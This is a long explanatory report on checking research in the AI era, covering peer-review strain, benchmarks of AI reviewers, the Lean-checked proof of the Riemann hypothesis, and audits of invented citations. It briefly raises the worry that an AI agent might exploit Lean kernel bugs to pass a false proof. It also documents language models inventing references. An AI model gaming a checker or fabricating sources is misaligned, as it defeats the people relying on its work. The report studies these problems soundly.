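The number of reviewers has not grown as fast as the number of submissions. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for conferences on language technology, received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May. Over the same months, its reviewer pool grew from 8,633 to 10,636, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026). If each paper needs three reviews, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 papers per reviewer.

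Some reviewers have used chatbots to write their reviews. Pangram classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated (*Nature*, cited in Ma). That would be about 16,000 of the 76,139 reviews counted in ICLR (2026), *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*. The organisers ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. They didn't discard those reviews automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may have used AI only to polish a sound review. Repeat offenders lose their place in the reviewer pool.

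ICLR also searched submissions for citations of nonexistent works, and rejected papers only after at least three people had checked the flagged entries. For text in general, it passed high AI scores to area chairs as a warning. The difference makes sense because people can check whether a cited work exists, but can't verify a fault from machine-like style alone.

A security flaw in a shared platform can also disrupt review at this scale. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, which many of these conferences use, and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers restored every score to its pre-discussion value and gave each paper a new area chair.

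### AI reviewers

If the number of reviewers can't grow, software might do part of their work. The 21% recall in *The Verification Bottleneck* is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't specify the models or errors behind it, and tests from 2026 give much higher figures.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which a reader can notice only by knowing what ought to be there. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged its absence.

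Combining systems helped, though less than the individual scores suggest. Of 100 errors, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the commercial tool Refine.ink missed 29, 40, 58 and 43 respectively. If their misses were unrelated, all four would have missed only about three of the 100 (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43). All eleven systems missed the same seven, so their misses were correlated.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, added a test for false alarms. They had language models insert 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave altered and unaltered copies to twelve AI reviewers. The errors ranged from a slipped decimal to a conclusion that contradicted the abstract. The best system in astrophysics caught 70.6% of the errors, and the best in machine learning caught 81.1%. Most systems had false-positive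 rates below 10% on the unaltered copies, and the main source of false positives was objections to the mathematics. Detection can depend heavily on the model. With the same one-line instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

Misreported citations were the hardest to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical, the system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, must fetch and read the cited papers to check that they support the claims, and it caught 46.7% of these errors. No other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, three systems without that requirement did slightly better than Skepthical, catching 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned that literature. If so, software that relies on what it learned in training will do worst on obscure sources, which human reviewers are also least likely to check.

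A third benchmark, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), reports 71.6% recall for its best configuration. Its developers warn that the language models that planted the errors may share habits with the models that looked for them, so the test may favour errors that such models easily notice. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to write harder ones. Real errors may be harder still, and nobody knows how common each kind is. The results therefore support only the conclusion that the best current models probably beat a single hurried human at finding planted errors that a careful reader could find in the text. Companies have released stronger models since these tests.

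The cost is also low. GPT-5.5 reviewed Litvak's papers for about $0.30 each, or roughly $12,000 for all 40,458 papers at ICLR 2027. Refine.ink, at about $50 a paper, would cost around $2 million. But GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were right. Someone who spent two minutes checking each comment would need about an hour and forty minutes per paper, not much less than Arbuzov and colleagues allow for a full review. AI reviewing saves labour only if few of its comments are wrong or if it ranks them so that people can stop checking early.

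AI reviewers also give more consistent verdicts than people in some tests. *APRES* (2026) found that panels of language models disagreed with one another less often than the NeurIPS committees had. They look less consistent on a stricter measure, which requires a model to give a paper the same score in all ten runs. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers, in which the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, did this only 56.5% of the time.

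Consistency would be a risk if many venues used the same model, because any blind spot or bias would affect reviews at all of them. At present, an author whose paper meets an unsympathetic committee can try another. Authors can also run the model before they submit. Honest authors will use it to fix mistakes, but a fabricator can keep revising until the model finds no more problems.

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy allowing limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference between the two groups in decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy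 admitted a use that it forbade. The experiment therefore compares two policies that many reviewers broke, and provides little evidence about the effect of AI itself.

Other organizations have moved past testing. AAAI used AI reviews at its 2026 conference. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process.

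### Limiting, charging and sharing the work

Preprint servers, conferences and journals are also trying to reduce V or raise K through their rules. arXiv had already stopped accepting unreviewed computer-science surveys, so a survey must now wait months for a review decision before it can appear there. According to *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026), arXiv also capped individual submissions in autumn 2026. The cap is apparently two papers a month, the figure given in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). That allows 24 papers a year, so it should inconvenience few people who write their own.

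ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, and to one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Under its author guidelines, the conference will reject excess papers at random. The first limit affects almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The second responds to the roughly 20% of 2026 submissions that supplied no reviewer. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, though some were excellent. The chairs acknowledge that the second limit will hurt some researchers from other fields and tempt qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

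Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the new-author rule and found that it would save only about 4% of reviewing hours. Newcomers made up 29% of the authors in the model but led 76% of the papers the rule blocked. The model gives newcomers the same range of ability as everyone else, but ICLR accepted their papers at half the usual rate, so the rule may block more weak papers than the simulation suggests. The number of rated papers still more than doubled in the year the rule took effect. In the simulation, a stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of the hours but also blocked about 6% of the best papers.

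Requiring authors to review makes reviewing capacity grow with the number of submissions. At ICLR 2026, every submission had to have an author registered to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors was qualified. Each paper needs three or four reviews, so such an author supplies about as many as the paper uses. Reviews still fall short because some papers have no qualified author and some people count the same reviewing toward several papers. Under the rules in ICML's *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, reviewers who neglect their duties may have all their own papers rejected.

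People forced to review may do the minimum or hand the job to a chatbot. ACL Rolling Review reached the limits of compulsory reviewing in May 2026, when it raised the load on authors with several papers and lowered the qualifications for reviewers at short notice. Its editors acknowledged that this might harm review quality. Screening for fraud would not have solved the problem, since the editors said most of the excess papers were submitted in good faith.

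A fee would shift some of the burden of checking back to submitters. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest one that rises with the number of papers an author has under review, so that someone who submits one or two pays little. They worry about its effect on researchers without funds and about penalising people who produce a lot of good work. They also found that AI-written submissions rose more at business schools that had earlier responded strongly to a ranking based on publication counts. Universities that reward publication counts would have to change too, because a school that pays bonuses for publications can pay the fee.

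Arbuzov and colleagues propose redesigning the process instead. An AI program would first screen out papers with basic faults. Researchers who had submitted other papers would then rank the rest from short standardised summaries, with twenty people assessing each paper. Only about the top 30% would get full reviews. They estimate that for ICLR 2027 this would take 87 working years instead of 188 and improve the selection of papers. The saving depends on the untested assumption that an author ranking summaries judges about as well as a reviewer reading the paper.

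A summary can't show whether a paper's analysis supports its claims. In this design, the AI program and the final reviewers would have to catch the errors, and papers that fell in between would get no written review. Every accepted paper would still get three full readings, as now, so all the savings would come from papers the conference doesn't publish.

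## Proofs and results that a machine can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, a referee would need almost seven years to read one. Mathematicians nevertheless certified the proof the next day, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

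### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first states the theorem in Lean's language: for any whole numbers m and n, if m = 2a and n = 2b, there is a whole number c such that m + n = 2c. The author then supplies a + b as c. This leaves the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which the author proves by citing the distributive law from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

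Lean expands these instructions into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of Lean's few axioms. If the author had offered a + b + 1, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

Authors rarely write every step of a proof. They use "tactics", programs that fill in the routine parts. Nobody has to trust a tactic, or an AI model that writes proofs, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. The kernel's running time depends on the length of the proof and the amount of calculation in it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker went through the 1.47 million definitions and theorems behind Alpöge's result in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor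 threads, or about three and a half hours of work for a single thread.

Translating mathematics into formal language used to be the most laborious part of checking it by machine. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days. AI's ability to generate text quickly adds to the load on referees and fact-checkers, but in mathematics it also supplies the formal text that machines can check easily.

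### How mathematicians certified the Riemann proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles (gets through Lean without errors), whether it proves that statement or only a lookalike, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers all four for Alpöge's code.

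Under the Riemann hypothesis, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored the statement to the proof.

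Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. But code can redefine a term so that a trivial theorem looks impressive. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the theorem using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Kernel bugs had become a serious worry a few months earlier. AI systems are now good at finding software flaws, and in August 2026 Lean's creator published two reports on bugs in the kernel. Some feared that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had seen no agent attempt this unless asked to.

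Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), and a false proof would have to get past all of them. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche, the official kernel and several checkers that outsiders had written in different programming languages all accepted the Riemann proof. Separately written checkers can still share a bug, but the risk is much smaller than with AI reviewers of scientific papers, which often miss the same errors.

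On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day it had compiled at the University of Waterloo and six checkers had accepted it, in a five-hour run. The theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to judge their meaning again. A journal would have to referee a completely rewritten prose proof from the beginning.

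Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. The verdicts came from the checkers, so neither result depended on Claude's opinion, which would have created a conflict of interest. Both mathematicians also published files that let other people repeat the work.

On the same day, Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in prose and without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems that AI models found in it. Someone who understands the argument still has to decide whether each problem is real.

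Checking at this scale also needs large computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which de Moura says current external checkers can't handle.

### What people still have to judge

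The kernel checks only that a proof proves its formal statement. Xena's post gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A more dangerous mistake is to add a condition that no number can meet, because the theorem then becomes trivially true and the kernel accepts its proof.

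A definition can hide the same kind of error. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formally stated conjectures, omits a related hypothesis about Dedekind zeta functions because of how Mathlib defines them. Mathlib uses an infinite sum, and Lean returns 0 wherever the sum has no proper value, so the formal versions have zeros that the actual functions don't.

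Alpöge's proof was easy in this respect because its statement is short and its definitions were already in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because most wrong definitions would have made the theorem unprovable.

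Sometimes the code and the paper are about different theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about roughly one in eight of the papers with code. Wiki Education found the same problem in student articles that cited real sources for things the sources didn't contain. In both cases, someone has to compare the claim with the supporting document.

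A Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof even when both prove the same theorem. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which Torres summarises, shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, but the Lean check isn't evidence that the written explanation is sound.

A correct proof may also be of little use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete another team's formal proof about sphere packing. The original team tried to tidy up the AI's code and concluded that it was better to throw it away. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof could only be useful as material for other mathematicians to build on.

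The Riemann proof settled an open question, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page reading guide, written with three AI systems, still reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove.

### The review queue at Mathlib

People review everything that enters Mathlib, even though Lean has already checked the proofs. They judge whether the definitions are right, whether a theorem is general enough for others to use, and whether it fits the rest of the library. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) notes that there are usually several possible designs, some far easier to use than others.

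Anyone may comment on a proposed change to Mathlib. The project has 32 designated reviewers, who can recommend a change for acceptance, and 28 maintainers, who make the final decision (Rothgang 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Reviewers recommended about a third of the accepted changes before a maintainer approved them.

The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* calls the review queue the main constraint on the library's growth, with about 300 changes waiting and a median wait of around two weeks. Those figures are probably about a year old, since the plan sets targets for September 2026. The backlog predates AI-written proofs. Commelin (2022), writing in *PSA*, acknowledged a "minor crisis" in the queue on the maintainers' behalf.

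AI has since added to the load. Rothgang warns that contributions whose authors don't understand them could burn out reviewers and maintainers, even when the authors mean well. Mathlib requires contributors to disclose AI use and forbids AI-written comments. Some AI-written mathematics now goes into a separate library, Tau Ceti, which has more than 3 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.5 million.

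AI reviewers haven't been much help so far. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, gave AI agents 1,000 versions of proposed changes that all compiled. Mathlib had accepted half of them, and the rest had needed revision or were never accepted. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but identified only 12% of the others as unready. If it approved the remaining 88%, its approval lowered the odds that a change was unready by a factor of only 1.05 (0.92 / 0.88), compared with four for the imaginary journal at the start. The unready versions may have needed only small revisions, which are hard to predict, and newer models may do better.

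### Rerunning results and mapping arguments

Some work outside mathematics is partly checkable by machine. If researchers publish their data and code, anyone can run the code to see whether it produces the numbers in the paper. This can expose copying mistakes and results that the code never produced, but it can't show that the data are genuine or that the analysis suits the question. Rerunning the code reveals failures that someone reading only the paper would miss, according to Ma, but automated comparisons of papers with their published code and data still have low accuracy.

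Ma's proposed "blueprints" would make the rest of a paper easier to inspect. The idea comes from Lean projects, whose organisers split a long proof into a graph of short claims that people can work on separately. Rothgang describes a Lean project on Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about Fourier series. It had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or specialists in other fields. The organisers could accept work from people they didn't know because Lean checked each piece.

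In Ma's version, a scientist publishes a graph of a paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links that show which of these support, expand or contradict others. Suppose a study claims that a tutoring scheme raised test scores. The claim would link to the table of scores and to the assumption that pupils who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. A reviewer who doubts that assumption could see which conclusions depend on it without searching the prose.

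The author does this work once and every later checker benefits. If it takes the author five hours and saves each checker one, five checkers are needed to recover the time, and most papers get fewer than that before publication. Ma has built a prototype and concedes that a good graph requires expert judgement.

A larger weakness is that a "supports" link is only the author's assertion, and no kernel can reject it. AI could also produce a plausible graph as easily as it writes a plausible paper. Blueprints might therefore make each check faster, but they wouldn't restore the effort that used to deter careless authors.

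### Claims that start from observation

Ma acknowledges that science outside mathematics has no equivalent of formal proof. A Lean proof starts from definitions and axioms that mathematicians accept, while a claim about the world starts from an observation. An investigator could write in Lean that any fragment with certain markings comes from a certain missile, and that the fragment found outside the school has those markings. The kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows, but someone would still have to examine the metal and check whether the rule about markings is reliable.

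Formal checking is most useful when the likely mistake is in the reasoning, but in most rumours and faulty chatbot answers, the mistake is in a premise. Formal checking also requires precise definitions, which ordinary words often lack. Before a computer could check that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign with a major label, people would have to agree on which bands were grunge and which labels were major.

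The limit applies even to Lean's own tools. De Moura points out that the proof about con-leche covers its checking method, but the compiler that turns it into a running program may contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust, so that mathematicians can run both versions and compare the results.

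## Libraries and bibliographic records

Formal checking can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but scholars take most of their premises from other people's publications. To judge whether a publication supports a claim, a reader must first know that it exists and get a copy. Libraries have helped readers do both for centuries. The software that now screens reference lists for works invented by AI depends on bibliographic records that librarians, publishers and indexing services maintain.

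### What a library vouches for

Librarians choose books based on reviews, the publisher's reputation and what their readers are likely to want or need. They can't check whether each book is accurate, and public libraries deliberately stock books that contradict one another. National libraries are even less selective. British publishers have to send the British Library a copy of every printed book, accurate or not. A book's presence in a library is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true.

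A catalogue record reliably shows only that a work exists and which work it is. The cataloguer usually works from the book itself, or copies the record of another library that did, and notes the title, author, publisher, date and edition. A separate list of authors distinguishes those who share a name.

Publishers create most bibliographic records for journal articles. They register a DOI (digital object identifier), a code that still leads to the article if its web address changes, and give the title and authors to a registry such as Crossref. The registry doesn't assess the research, so an article from a paper mill can have a valid DOI.

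Libraries also preserve copies, which show what a text said when the library acquired it. Reference librarians can attest to which catalogues they searched and what they found there.

### How an existence check works

Sixteen papers at leading AI conferences cite a 2020 paper called "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". No paper has that title. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found the reference while checking 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and computer-security conferences.

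The software first splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. It then looks for the title among its earlier results, in the computer science bibliography DBLP, in Google Scholar and finally on the open web, stopping as soon as it finds a match. If every search fails, a language model reads the reference again in case the software split it wrongly, and the search starts over.

To decide what counts as a match, the software measures how similar the cited title is to each title it finds. A common formula is

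similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer title)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The closest real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Turning one into the other takes 33 edits, and the longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/78, or 0.58. The threshold was 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title, so the software flagged the reference. A person then recognised a real paper under a garbled title. The mistake may have started with OpenReview's "cite" button, which returned the wrong title.

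*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks references using more than the title. It first looks up any identifier, such as a DOI or a book's ISBN. If there is none, it searches for the first author's surname and the title, and retrieves up to ten candidates. It doesn't restrict the search by year, because that would exclude the right paper when the reference gives the wrong year. It multiplies scores for title, authors, year and venue, and accepts the best candidate if the product is above 0.70. For books, it can consult the Library of Congress and Open Library.

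A lower matching threshold flags fewer real works that an author cited carelessly, but accepts more invented references that resemble real works.

### Why real works get flagged

A search may find nothing only because the database doesn't include the work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, reports on 904 references that researchers had failed to link to the publications of the ACM, a large computing society. Semantic Scholar, a broader index, had a matching title for 665 of them. Databases are least complete for theses, workshop papers, technical reports and journals in languages other than English, so authors who cite obscure work will get the most false alarms.

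Errors in reading a reference can produce even more false reports of invented citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdraws its earlier version's claim that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. The first audit extracted the citations from PDF files, which often lose the spaces between words, so the software read some DOIs together with the text that followed. It then looked up the combined string and counted each failed lookup as an invented identifier. It also extracted nothing from 16 of the surveys.

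İlter then read the references from the authors' source files and found 13 invented ones among 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. None of the 939 "phantoms" in the first audit was among the 13. The better software still left 326 doubtful references for a person to judge. Of these, 230 were real works, 79 were blog posts, reports and similar material, and four remained unresolved. İlter used Claude to help prepare the verdicts, and nobody checked them independently.

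Nine of the 13 invented references combined pieces of real ones. One cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with its correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and a longer title. A program that only looked up the identifier would have confirmed the reference. İlter also recommends that checkers report "not found" separately from "not checked", because a refused or timed-out database request provides no evidence about the work.

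False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 real and faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 91.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. If 20 of every 1,000 references were faulty, it would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 158 real ones. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest share of correct alarms among the independent checkers, about 16%, but it would miss more than half of the faulty references.

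Letting a model search databases didn't necessarily help. GPT-5.1 with database access caught 96.7% of the faulty references but also flagged 47.8% of the real ones, since it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only when several databases lack it or the details conflict. Their own two-stage system, which passes only uncertain cases to a language model, caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They call this performance an upper bound because they developed the system's first stage alongside the test.

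Free reference-checking tools did badly on a small set of real documents. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the 33 problematic references.

A person has to check each citation that software flags. GhostCite's software flagged only 2,530 of 2.2 million citations, but sixteen research assistants needed about a month to review them, checking each at least twice. If they worked full time, that was about an hour of work per flagged citation. They found that 51.4% were real works, 19.4% were websites or other non-academic sources, and 29.2% were invalid. Of the invalid citations, 603 were ones nobody could trace and 136 had wrong details, such as the AugMix title.

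### How many published references are invented

The best-known audit of references, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, all in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of journal articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had an identifier that software could look up.

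CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit of references in biomedical papers. Software fetched the record behind each reference's identifier and compared the two. It filtered out differences that looked harmless, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit recorded a wrong identifier if the title turned up in any of the four, and classed the reference as fabricated if it didn't.

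The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and among papers from January and February 2026 that the audit covered, one in 277. Review articles, which doctors and guideline writers rely on for summaries of the evidence, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 checked references were invented, all on the article's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

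The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team didn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated citations the system missed. The audit also couldn't determine what caused the increase. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear, but paper mills and deliberate fraud could have contributed.

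Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, including references without identifiers. They measured how far the share of titles without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. This comparison corrects for ordinary errors and gaps in the databases, but it can't show which individual references are invented. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

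| Audit | What it counted | Per 10,000 references |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit, PubMed Central, late 2025 | Titles in no database, among references with an identifier | About 1.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central, August 2025 | Rise in unmatched titles since before ChatGPT | 27 |
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | Untraceable works and serious errors, confirmed by hand | 3.4 |
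| İlter, 50 AI surveys, 2025–2026 | Invented works, confirmed by hand | 14 |

The first two rows describe the same archive within a few months of each other but differ about twentyfold. The *Lancet* audit left out 28.5 million references without identifiers. Most invented works probably appear among these, because an author who gives no identifier has less to get wrong. The other estimate could be too high if authors now cite more recent or unusual works that databases lack. Estimates also vary for a single conference. The company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or 1.1%. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an audit by Russinovich and colleagues, which found at least two probably invented citations in about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security. The audits that compare years all show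 the number of invented citations rising quickly, but their estimates of its size differ greatly.

Existing checks stop few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among real ones, so rejecting obviously bad papers would not remove most of the invented references. In the survey that accompanied GhostCite, 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Automated checking would be cheap, at a few cents per paper in the Russinovich audit, plus the labour of reviewing the references it flags.

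An invented work can also acquire its own records. Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' references, and GhostCite describes a supposed 2018 article on computer hardware that appears there although the journal never published it. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. This avoids accusing authors who cite obscure works, but a fabricated title would also pass if enough people copied it. A library record made from the book or article itself doesn't have this weakness.

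### When the source exists but says something else

Checking that a cited work exists doesn't catch citations to real works that don't support the sentence. Scholars made this mistake long before chatbots. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of studies of medical journals, which estimated that 25.4% of citations misstate their source and 11.9% do so seriously. A 2017 recalculation by Mogull, which Samsonau cites, put the total at 14.5%, with most of the errors serious. Rates in individual studies range from 6.7% to more than 80%, so the average depends heavily on which journals researchers sampled and how strict they were.

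Misquotation is nevertheless far more common than invention. An average paper had 45 references in 2019. If 11.9% of them seriously misstate their source, that is about five per paper. At the rates for PubMed Central in the table, the same paper would have between 0.006 and 0.12 invented references, which would make misquotation roughly 40 to 900 times as common. Wiki Education also found that far more AI-written student articles misused real sources than cited invented ones. A journal that only checked whether references exist would remove a small part of the problem, although an invented reference may be a sign that the author didn't read the others.

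The AugMix reference was itself misreported. Samsonau's paper on citation checking states that GhostCite documented "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers", but GhostCite had identified a real paper cited under the wrong title. An existence check would pass Samsonau's citation because GhostCite exists, and only a reader who opened GhostCite would notice the error. Such errors spread because authors copy one another's references. A 2003 study of repeated misprints, which Samsonau also cites, estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations without reading the original.

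Many misquotations are subtle. Liu and colleagues sort them into nine types, which include changing a number and turning a finding about Twitter into a claim about all social media. They tested eight language models on 1,453 citations, including many that people had deliberately distorted. The models had the most trouble with errors that require understanding the source to detect, such as stretching a finding too far. Two annotators working separately also disagreed on some of the types.

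### Copies of what a source once said

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the text that the author read. A 2014 study by Klein and colleagues found that one in five scholarly articles suffered from "reference rot", meaning that web pages they cited had vanished or changed. Libraries and organizations such as the Internet Archive therefore keep dated copies. If a ministry revises its page after a reporter quotes an unemployment figure from it, a copy from the day of the article shows that the reporter quoted the figure correctly, though not which figure is right. This works only if somebody saved the page before it changed.

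Dates can also expose circular sourcing, in which Wikipedia cites a site that copied the claim from Wikipedia. Archived copies and Wikipedia's edit history may show that the claim appeared in the article first.

Invented references to unpublished archival material are harder to disprove than invented books. A published book is usually listed in many catalogues, while a letter may exist in one box whose catalogue entry describes only the whole collection. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American*, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*, that staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. The library estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, some of which cite invented documents. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose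 archives many historians use, has warned researchers that chatbots make up archival references.

### The reference desk

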